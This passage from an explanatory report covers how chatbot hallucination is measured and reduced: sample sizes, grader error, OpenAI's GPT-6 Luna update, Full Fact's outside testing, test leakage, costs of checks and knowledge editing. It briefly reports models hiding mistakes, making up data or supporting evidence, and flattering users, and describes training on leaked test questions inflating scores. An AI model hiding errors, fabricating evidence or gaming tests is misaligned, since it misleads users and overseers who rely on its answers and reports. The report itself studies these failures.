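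The more of the flagged conversations involve models older than both versions being compared, the less this bias affects OpenAI's figures. The August results are better evidence than the September claim, because Sol's error rates fell about as much on questions OpenAI chose by subject as on questions it chose because an earlier model had failed.

Counting flags doesn't give the error rate either, because the count can double when the developer makes the flag button easier to find. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, the developer needs to grade a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained about them. The developer can also sample different kinds of conversation separately and weight each result by that kind's share of all conversations. If 20% of conversations depend heavily on facts and 10% of those contain an error, and 1% of the rest do, the overall rate is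 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

Reports of single incidents have the same limitation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Not solved* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data, and set out how it would report such cases in future. Incident reports can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to test for, but six cases out of an unknown number of uses don't give a rate.

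### How many answers does a comparison need?

Two samples of answers will rarely have exactly the same error rate, even if they come from the same version. The number of answers a tester needs depends on the size of the change they want to detect and on how often they are prepared to be wrong. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. If the old error rate is p₁ and the new one p₂, the number of answers needed from each version is about

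n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 5% to 6%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,150

So the tester has to grade about 16,300 answers, half from each version, to detect one additional false answer per hundred. Other changes need very different numbers:

| Old error rate | New error rate | Answers needed per version |
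|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | about 42,600 |
| 5% | 5.5% | about 31,200 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,150 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 24% | about 1,680 |

In the first, third and last rows, the error rate rises by a fifth. The rise is easiest to detect when errors are already common, so it makes sense to test on hard questions. OpenAI similarly says it chose its prompts because they provide a sensitive signal over time. However, a change on hard questions may not carry over to easy ones.

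Putting the same questions to both versions also helps, because the tester can then ignore the questions on which the versions do equally well or badly. Suppose both versions are wrong on 3% of questions, only the old one on another 2% and only the new one on another 3%. The error rates are again 5% and 6%, but the tester needs only

7.84 × (0.05 − 0.01²) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,900

questions, where 0.05 is the share on which exactly one version is wrong.

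Changes between real versions can be about this small. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 found major errors in 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. Detecting the rise from 7.3% to 8.8% with separate samples would take about 5,150 responses per version. OpenAI used thousands of prompts, so the rise could well be real, but a test with a few hundred would probably have missed it.

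Frequent testing produces false alarms. A developer who runs a comparison every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one in a year, even if the chatbot never changes. The usual remedies are to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm or to repeat any test that raises one, and both need more answers from the chatbot.

### When the grader is wrong

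Few testers can grade thousands of answers by hand. The two students who checked claims for Fan and colleagues took about ten hours to check some 120, so 8,150 claims would take nearly 700 hours at that pace. Simpler facts would be faster to check than research papers, but most developers use a language model as the grader and accept that it makes mistakes.

If the true error rate is e, and the grader marks a share s of false answers and a share f of true ones as false, the measured error rate is

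e × s + (1 − e) × f

A grader that catches 80% of false answers but also marks 5% of true ones as false will measure an actual error rate of 5% as 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%, and more than half of the answers it marks as false will be true. It will measure an actual rate of 6% as 9.5%, so a rise of one percentage point looks like 0.75 points, and the tester needs about 23,100 answers per version to detect it instead of 8,150.

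A tester who knows s and f can reverse the calculation:

true error rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the first version, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 5%. To estimate s and f, people have to grade a sample of the same answers, including some that the model accepted. The correction fixes the average but doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot works only if the grader makes the same mistakes with both. If an updated grader wrongly marks 6% of true answers as false instead of 5%, the measured error rate rises by nearly one point although the chatbot hasn't changed. OpenAI warns readers not to directly compare scores in different safety reports, because its graders, data and policies change. The safe procedure is to regrade the old version's answers with the new grader.

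Some grading errors remain even then. The grader may find short, plain statements easier to check than long, hedged ones, so a change in the chatbot's style can shift the measured rate. The grader may also share the chatbot's errors and so grade it too generously, as Kim and colleagues found. Web access helps, but not when the sources are false, as they were with bixonimania.

Test results can also differ from what happens in use. In simulated conversations, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor. OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried the model on real traffic. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference. The simulations were deliberately difficult, which may explain the result, but a trial on real traffic can also miss rare failures if the trial is too small.

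### The case of GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans on 7 October 2026, and replaced it on 29 October with a new version of the same name. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures. The rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI published the report on the day of the update, so it knew about the increase when it released the new version.

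The aim of the update was to make answers shorter and less flattering. The new version's scores also fell on OpenAI's tests of health answers, which run from 0 to 100:

| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
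| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, so shorter answers don't explain the drop. In August the adjustment was 2.99 points for every 500 characters. If OpenAI still used that rate, the adjustment added about 2.3 points for the shorter answers, and the score fell by about 4.5 points before adjustment, compared with 2.2 after it.

The size of the rise in factual errors is harder to judge because OpenAI showed it only in a chart without numbers. The six measures are probably the two error rates on each of the three prompt sets. If the two versions were equally accurate and the six measures were independent, the new version would look worse on all six by chance one time in 64. But both rates for a prompt set come from the same answers, so the chance may be closer to one in eight. A worse result on all six is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds,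 unless the differences are large.

If the six measures are the ones OpenAI used in August, the share of responses with at least one error rose in the new version, along with the share of claims that were false. Cutting padding could explain only the rise in false claims. If a chatbot drops true but trivial statements and keeps its false ones, a larger share of its claims is false, although readers see no more falsehoods than before.

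There is a reasonable case for the release. A flattering chatbot may confirm a user's false belief, and questions that contain no such belief won't reveal this. OpenAI had also seen in 2025 how much flattery could harm its product. But according to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed noted that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations and no comparison of how flattering the two versions were. Outsiders could see that accuracy had fallen but not how much less flattering the chatbot had become.

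The drawbacks also mostly affect people who don't pay. The updated Luna is the normal model for people who use ChatGPT on the free plan or without an account, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only when they have used up their GPT-6 messages. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, published after the change, notes that OpenAI didn't claim to have eliminated flattery and that the chatbot still made up supporting evidence.

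Continual evaluation is meant to detect declines, and OpenAI's measurements detected one within three weeks of the previous release, but this didn't oblige the company to act. A developer could commit in advance to acting on such results, for example by promising not to release a version whose error rate has risen by more than a stated amount.

### Testing from outside

Outsiders can ask questions that a company's own tests leave out, although they can't choose which version the company releases. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in the UK, argues that AI companies shouldn't grade their own models. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the first report, they graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested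 subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

The graders used five criteria: whether answers were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent over time and across wordings, and balanced on questions that matter to democracy. A chatbot can do well on one criterion and badly on another, for example by consistently giving an answer that was right last year but is now out of date.

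Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions. But some models presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

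Asking a chatbot the same question every day for ten weeks can show whether its answer varies at random, changes once and stays changed, or is consistently wrong. If the chatbot answers wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, a tester who asked only on Monday would record a success and miss the error. An outsider can't tell why an answer changed, though, because the company may have updated the model or its instructions, or the search tool may have found a different page.

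The design is less suited to estimating an overall error rate. A chatbot that answers 22 questions a day for 70 days gives 1,540 answers, but answers to the same question resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between them, 1,540 such answers carry as much information about the error rate as

1,540 ÷ (1 + 69ρ)

answers to different questions. With ρ = 0.5, that is about 43. If every answer is the same each time, ρ is 1 and the number is 22. Asking for another ten weeks would add almost nothing, while a second set of 22 questions would double the figure.

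### Questions and corrections that leak

A fixed list of questions becomes less useful as a test over time. Once the questions and answers are on the web, they can end up in a model's training text, and a developer may also train on them deliberately. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 out of 1,000 test questions wrong, and 300 of the questions, including 30 it got wrong, then enter the training text. If the next version gets all 300 right and is otherwise unchanged, its measured error rate falls from 10% to 7%, but its error rate on new questions is still 10%.

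Keeping the questions private slows leakage, and when Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it dropped the questions it had published. New questions avoid the problem but may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the old and new versions of the chatbot both have to answer them. A developer can arrange that, but an outsider often can't because the old version is no longer available. A practical compromise is to keep a private list for comparisons over time and add some new questions in every round. If a chatbot improves on the old questions but not on the new ones, leakage is a likely cause.

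Developers may train a chatbot on the conversations that users flag, since each one shows a known failure. If they later test it on the same conversations, a lower error rate may mean only that the chatbot has learned those particular corrections.

Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers with its report so that others can check its judgements. It plans more reports over the following year, and chatbots with web search could look up the answers to any questions it reuses. That would help users who ask those questions, but it wouldn't show that the chatbots had become more reliable on anything else.

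Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee even the narrow improvement. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported on a separate exercise in which it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and the royal family. Several models gave misinformation before Full Fact had written about the claims, and several did so afterwards. The later failures are more telling because a web search could by then have found a correction. To learn whether a chatbot has improved more generally, and not just picked up a published correction, testers also have to ask about false claims that nobody has corrected yet.

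## What do these checks cost, and what would have to be rebuilt?

When tests show that a chatbot gives too many false answers, its developer has to choose a remedy. Some remedies add computing to every answer, while others need one round of training. Most also eliminate some right answers. The most ambitious remedies would need a model that keeps learning after release.

### Recurring costs and one-off costs

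*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) rates how much computing common remedies need: low for calibration, moderate for self-reflection and repeated sampling, high for retrieval and fact-checking, and very high for fine-tuning.

These labels mix one-off costs with costs that recur on every answer. Suppose retraining a model costs as much as generating 10 million answers. A developer who instead generates ten extra samples per reply will have spent the same amount after a million replies, which a popular chatbot may give in a day. The labels are also inconsistent. The entry for fact-checking seems to describe SelfCheckGPT, since it gives the same score of 93.42 on biographical passages, but SelfCheckGPT works by repeated sampling, which the survey rates as moderate elsewhere.

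The next table shows how much work each method takes. It includes VeriFY, which trains a model to write out a check before it answers, and TruthRL, which rewards a model for declining to answer when it would be wrong. "Est." marks estimates. The figures for correct answers lost come from experiments with different models and questions, so they give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the methods.

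| Check | Extra computing per answer | Extra delay | Training | Right answers lost | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One answer per sample, plus comparisons | About one answer's time if samples run in parallel (est.) | None | 3 per 100 for Gemma-2-9B, 41 for Qwen2.5-3B | Outer program |
| Chain-of-Verification on a list of three names | 5 more calls to the model (est.) | 3 steps in a row (est.) | None | About a third of correct names | Outer program |
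| Probe | Almost none | Almost none (est.) | Small classifier and labelled answers | About half, at a useful threshold on SimpleQA | Access to activations |
| Web check of each claim | Up to 5 rounds of search per claim | Up to 5 rounds in a row (est.) | None | About 8 of 70 supported claims (est.) | Search system |
| VeriFY | 4 more short passages | Time to write them (est.) | Fine-tuning | 3 per 100 for Gemma-2-9B | Retraining |
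| TruthRL | None | None | Reinforcement learning | 1 per 100 for Llama 3.1 8B | Retraining |
| Continual evaluation | None, but about 16,300 graded answers to detect a rise from 5% to 6% | None | None | None | Separate testing program |

The delay depends on which steps have to wait for others. Ten samples can run at the same time if there is enough hardware, but Chain-of-Verification has to write its questions before it can answer them. Chatbots usually show each word as the model produces it, so a program that checks the finished answer has to hold the text back or correct it after the user has started reading. A probe avoids this because it scores each token as it appears.

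### Checking only the doubtful answers

Suppose that each extra sample costs as much as the original answer. Ten extra samples then make a reply cost 11 times as much. A cheaper program runs a quick test on every reply and takes the samples only when that test raises a flag. If f is the share of replies that it flags, k the number of extra samples and t the cost of the quick test, the average cost of a reply, measured in answers, is

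1 + fk + t

If the test flags 20% of replies, this comes to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 answers, plus the test.

Judging the samples takes additional computation. Farquhar and colleagues' method compares each new answer with one member of every existing group of matching answers. For ten samples, that takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. When the answer is a single date, a comparison can use more tokens than the answer. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence of a reply against 20 extra samples, so a ten-sentence reply requires 200 judgments.

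Caching makes extra samples cheaper. All the samples start from the same prompt, so a provider can process it once, store the result and charge less for using it again. Artificial Analysis lists cached input separately when it breaks down the cost of running its tests. Suppose that reading the prompt makes up 60% of the cost of an answer and that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Each extra sample then costs 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 times as much as an ordinary answer. With ten extra samples for every reply, the average cost per reply is 5.6 times that of an ordinary answer, instead of 11 times. If only a fifth of replies are sampled, it is 1.9 times instead of 3.

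The quick test will also miss some errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and the test flags 200 replies, including 70 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that sampling catches 80% of the wrong replies it examines and falsely flags 10% of the right ones.

| Per 1,000 replies | Sample every reply | Sample only flagged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra answers generated | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 80 | 56 |
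| Right answers withheld | 90 | 13 |
| Error rate among delivered answers | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Extra answers per error caught | 125 | 36 |

Catching the other 24 errors would take 8,000 more samples, or about 333 per error, and would withhold another 77 right answers. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the quick test tends to flag hard questions, and even right answers to those vary more.

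A probe that predicts disagreement between samples would suit the first stage. It tends to miss errors that the model repeats consistently, but the sampling stage would miss those too.

A program can also stop sampling once the answers clearly agree. RASC, a method from Lamba and colleagues, used about 70% fewer samples without losing accuracy. If a hallucination check could save as much, it would need three extra samples on average instead of ten. The chatbot would then generate an average of 4 answers per reply if it sampled every reply, or 1.6 if it sampled a fifth of them, plus the quick test.

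### From new instructions to new weights

How much a remedy costs also depends on which part of the system has to change. From the shallowest change to the deepest, the options are:

1. **Instructions.** Anyone can tell a chatbot to admit when it is unsure. This is routine and almost free, but Kalai and colleagues found that even stating a penalty for wrong answers didn't make models cautious enough.
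2. **An outer program.** It calls the model several times and compares the results or asks follow-up questions. It needs only ordinary access to the model. The engineering is routine, and companies already sell checking services.
3. **Access to activations.** Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe, so outside companies can do this with open models but not with ChatGPT. As a way to withhold answers, probes are still mostly research. Obeso and colleagues judged that theirs removed too many right answers for real use.
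4. **A search system.** It needs an index or a search service, a program that selects passages and rules about which sources to trust. Searching while writing an answer is routine by late 2026. A separate check of every claim is less practical because a reply with 20 claims could need up to 100 rounds of searching.
5. **Retraining.** Developers retrain models routinely, and refusal training was already part of Meta's work on Llama 3. Training a model to carry out a full check is newer, and Altinisik and colleagues tested VeriFY only on models with up to 12 billion weights.
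6. **A model that keeps learning.** It would correct its own weights after release without losing what it knew. This remains research.

The last option is attractive because the others leave the original mistake in the chatbot. An outer program that catches a false opening date for Thornby station has to catch it again each time the chatbot repeats it.

### Why new facts damage old ones

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new material damages what it learned before. Researchers have known about it since 1989. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trace it to a model's use of the same weights for everything it has learned. Changing those weights to fit one fact can change the model's answers about others.

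A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training text with the new. Lin and colleagues object that the amount of old text to replay keeps growing. Modern models are also trained in several stages, and a developer would have to preserve the results of each.

Adding facts can also cause hallucinations directly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short factual questions. To find out which answers the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. If none of these 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

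The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it got more test questions wrong. A straight-line formula described the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted so far, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has fitted. Suppose that half of the set is unknown. When the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.6%. Once it has fitted the unknown ones too, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

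Training on only unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes through the training set. On questions the base model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Stopping early avoided most of this harm, but by then the model had learned only a few of the unknown facts. Early stopping therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but is no use for correcting a fact such as a date.

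*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) may help explain how this happens. In the study, newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that Thornby opened in 1884 might then give 1884 for other stations.

### Confining the change

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on other facts it had known reliably. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

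Two changes to the training prevented most of the loss of known facts. The first updated only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and froze the rest of the model. The model still learned the question-and-answer format and kept 93% of the known facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones.

The other change, self-distillation, let the model learn new facts too. The researchers trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a frozen copy. During the main training, they penalized the model whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on the known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that restrict the weights instead of the predictions reached final accuracies of 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

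Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model forgets because it runs out of room. They taught it invented facts about places identified by either realistic names or random codes. It forgot almost nothing even after a million new facts when the places had random codes, but forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts when the names were realistic. For example, after learning that an invented town called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from interference between similar names. This is a problem for corrections, since most of them concern things that resemble others the model knows.

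Lin and colleagues try to avoid interference by storing facts in separate places. Their model has a memory layer with a million slots, and each token uses only a few of them. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that this fact uses much more than ordinary text does. The program ranks the slots by

share of the new text's memory use × log[(B + 1) ÷ (b + 1)]

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and b is how many of these batches use the slot. If all of them use it, the logarithm is 0 and training leaves the slot alone, since it may hold something general such as grammar. If none do, the natural logarithm is 6.9.

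The researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion weights, then tested them on Natural Questions. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA (a popular method that trains a small set of added weights) and by 11% with the memory layer.

That is a large improvement, but it required building the memory layer into the model before pre-training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can add one afterwards and reports little forgetting, though the model tested had only half a billion weights. Neither result shows that the method would work on a commercial chatbot learning from millions of users, some of whom would give it false information.

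### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing aims more narrowly to change chosen facts and leave everything else alone. In the best-known approach, a program locates the weights that seem to store a fact and calculates a small change that makes the new answer more probable. Other methods train a second network to predict the change, or store the new fact in added weights.

Suppose that a developer edits Thornby's opening date from 1871 to 1884. Researchers usually test four things:

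- *Reliability:* the model gives 1884 when it gets the question used for the edit.
- *Generalization:* it gives 1884 when the question has different wording.
- *Locality:* its answers about other subjects don't change.
- *Portability:* it can use the new date, for example to work out that Thornby opened after a station from 1876.

Published success rates for the reliability of model edits were around 96%, but in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 38.5% when they used six methods to correct a Llama 2 model's real mistakes. The older tests had given the model part of the answer. If the right answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", a test might supply "Horacio" whatever the model had written, then check whether "Coppola" came next. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid any later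 errors. Without this help, the score of one method, GRACE, fell from 98% to 1%.

Results got worse as edits accumulated. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was only about 10%. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) casts doubt on even some of the apparent successes. It tested edited models on questions that meant the opposite of the original ones, so that the new answer would be wrong. It concludes that most of the gains come from shortcuts, in which the model gives the new answer regardless of what the question means.

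A reasoning model can also abandon an edited fact while working through an answer. In one test, researchers edited a model to give "Dagobert" as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with that name, then wrote "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I.

Editing may even weaken the external checks that could make up for its failures. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The gentlest method left the model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU unchanged at 62.75%. But when the model was given a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, its accuracy on questions about unedited facts fell from 59% before the edits to 47% afterwards. Randomly changing the weights by a similar amount had almost no effect on a related measure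 of how well the model chose between its memory and a document.

This is one preprint by a single author, based on 174 test facts, and users would rarely face three conflicting documents every time. But Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and editing method scored no better than guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Every edit still counted as a success, so a developer who tested only the edited facts would have missed the problem.

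### Keeping corrections outside the weights

A simpler option is to store each correction as text, such as "Thornby station opened in 1884". When a question arrives, the program looks for relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares its version of this method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), with 12 editing methods.

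The next table shows the results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights after a long series of edits. Among the methods that change weights, AlphaEdit did best, and most of the others scored close to zero on all four measures. GRACE stores its corrections separately, but as internal activations instead of text.

| Right answers, % | Before editing | AlphaEdit | GRACE | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
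| Reliability | 2.7 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 84.4 |
| Generalization | 2.4 | 55.5 | 2.7 | 75.6 |
| Locality | 14.3 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| Portability | 3.7 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 46.4 |

GRACE often worked with the original question but almost never with a reworded one, so a program that stores corrections outside the weights must also recognize when two questions mean the same thing. Written notes make this easier, and the model can reason from them as it would from any other text. Even so, SCR failed on more than half of the portability questions.

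With the text approach, an editor can also read a note, trace its source and delete it if it is wrong. The notes still work when the developer replaces the model, whereas edits to the old model's weights are lost. But every question needs a lookup and a slightly longer prompt.

A memory of this kind can spread errors as easily as corrections. If any user could add a note that everyone else's chatbot would read, a prankster could spread a falsehood as the inventors of bixonimania did, but without having to write any papers. Someone has to check the notes before the program shares them. For most factual corrections, though, a text memory looks like the better choice in 2026, because it is already usable and mistakes in it are easy to undo.

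### Would companies and users accept the cost?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (The Conversation, 2025) that remedies based on uncertainty don't suit consumer chatbots. To estimate its uncertainty, a model has to consider several possible answers, which is expensive for a service with millions of queries a day. Users also expect confident answers, and Xing thought many would leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Xing made an exception for fields such as medicine and finance, where a mistake can cost more than the extra computing. *Why AI is still making things up* (Axios, 2025) reported that AI companies could do more about hallucination but put speed and scale first.

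The argument about cost applies to repeated sampling, but much less to the alternatives. A model trained with TruthRL abstains without extra computing, and sampling only doubtful replies reduces the number of answers generated from 11 to about 3. Companies already accept increases in computing of this size for other purposes. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, wrote more than eight times as many tokens at its highest thinking setting as at its lowest.

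Prices have also fallen since Xing wrote. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Luna matches GPT-5.6 Sol's factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. If so, eleven answers from Luna cost about 11% as much as one from Sol. But a rival that skips the checks gets the same low prices, so a company that checks every reply by repeated sampling is still at a disadvantage.

Whether the checks are worth the expense depends on how much harm an error would do. If an answer costs 0.2 cents to produce, sampling all 1,000 replies in the example costs $20 and catches 80 errors, or 25 cents per error. Sampling only the flagged replies costs $4 and catches 56, or about 7 cents per error. A company with a free trivia chatbot might not pay even that, whereas a law firm would pay far more to avoid citing a case that doesn't exist. This supports Xing's exception and suggests that the operator of a general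 chatbot could reserve expensive checks for legal, medical and financial questions.

The evidence on users is weaker. Users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, but users also drew public attention to the problem.

Companies have released models that often decline to answer. On Artificial Analysis' test of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of questions, more than the 30% that Xing thought would drive users away. Google isn't alone, since Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 14%. These releases show that developers are willing to risk losing users, but not that users like the result. The test questions are also much harder than most of what people ask. If a fifth of users' questions were that hard and the chatbot declined 30% of those, it would decline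 6% of all questions.

A chatbot can also look up a fact instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 with thinking and search answered 95% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, so it could have avoided every error by declining at most one question in twenty. Searching takes time and money, but the user gets an answer.

A company could measure how much users dislike abstention by randomly giving some of them a more cautious version of the chatbot and counting how many in each group still use it a few months later. Thumbs-up ratings wouldn't be enough, because a user who receives a confident false answer may like it until they find out it is wrong.
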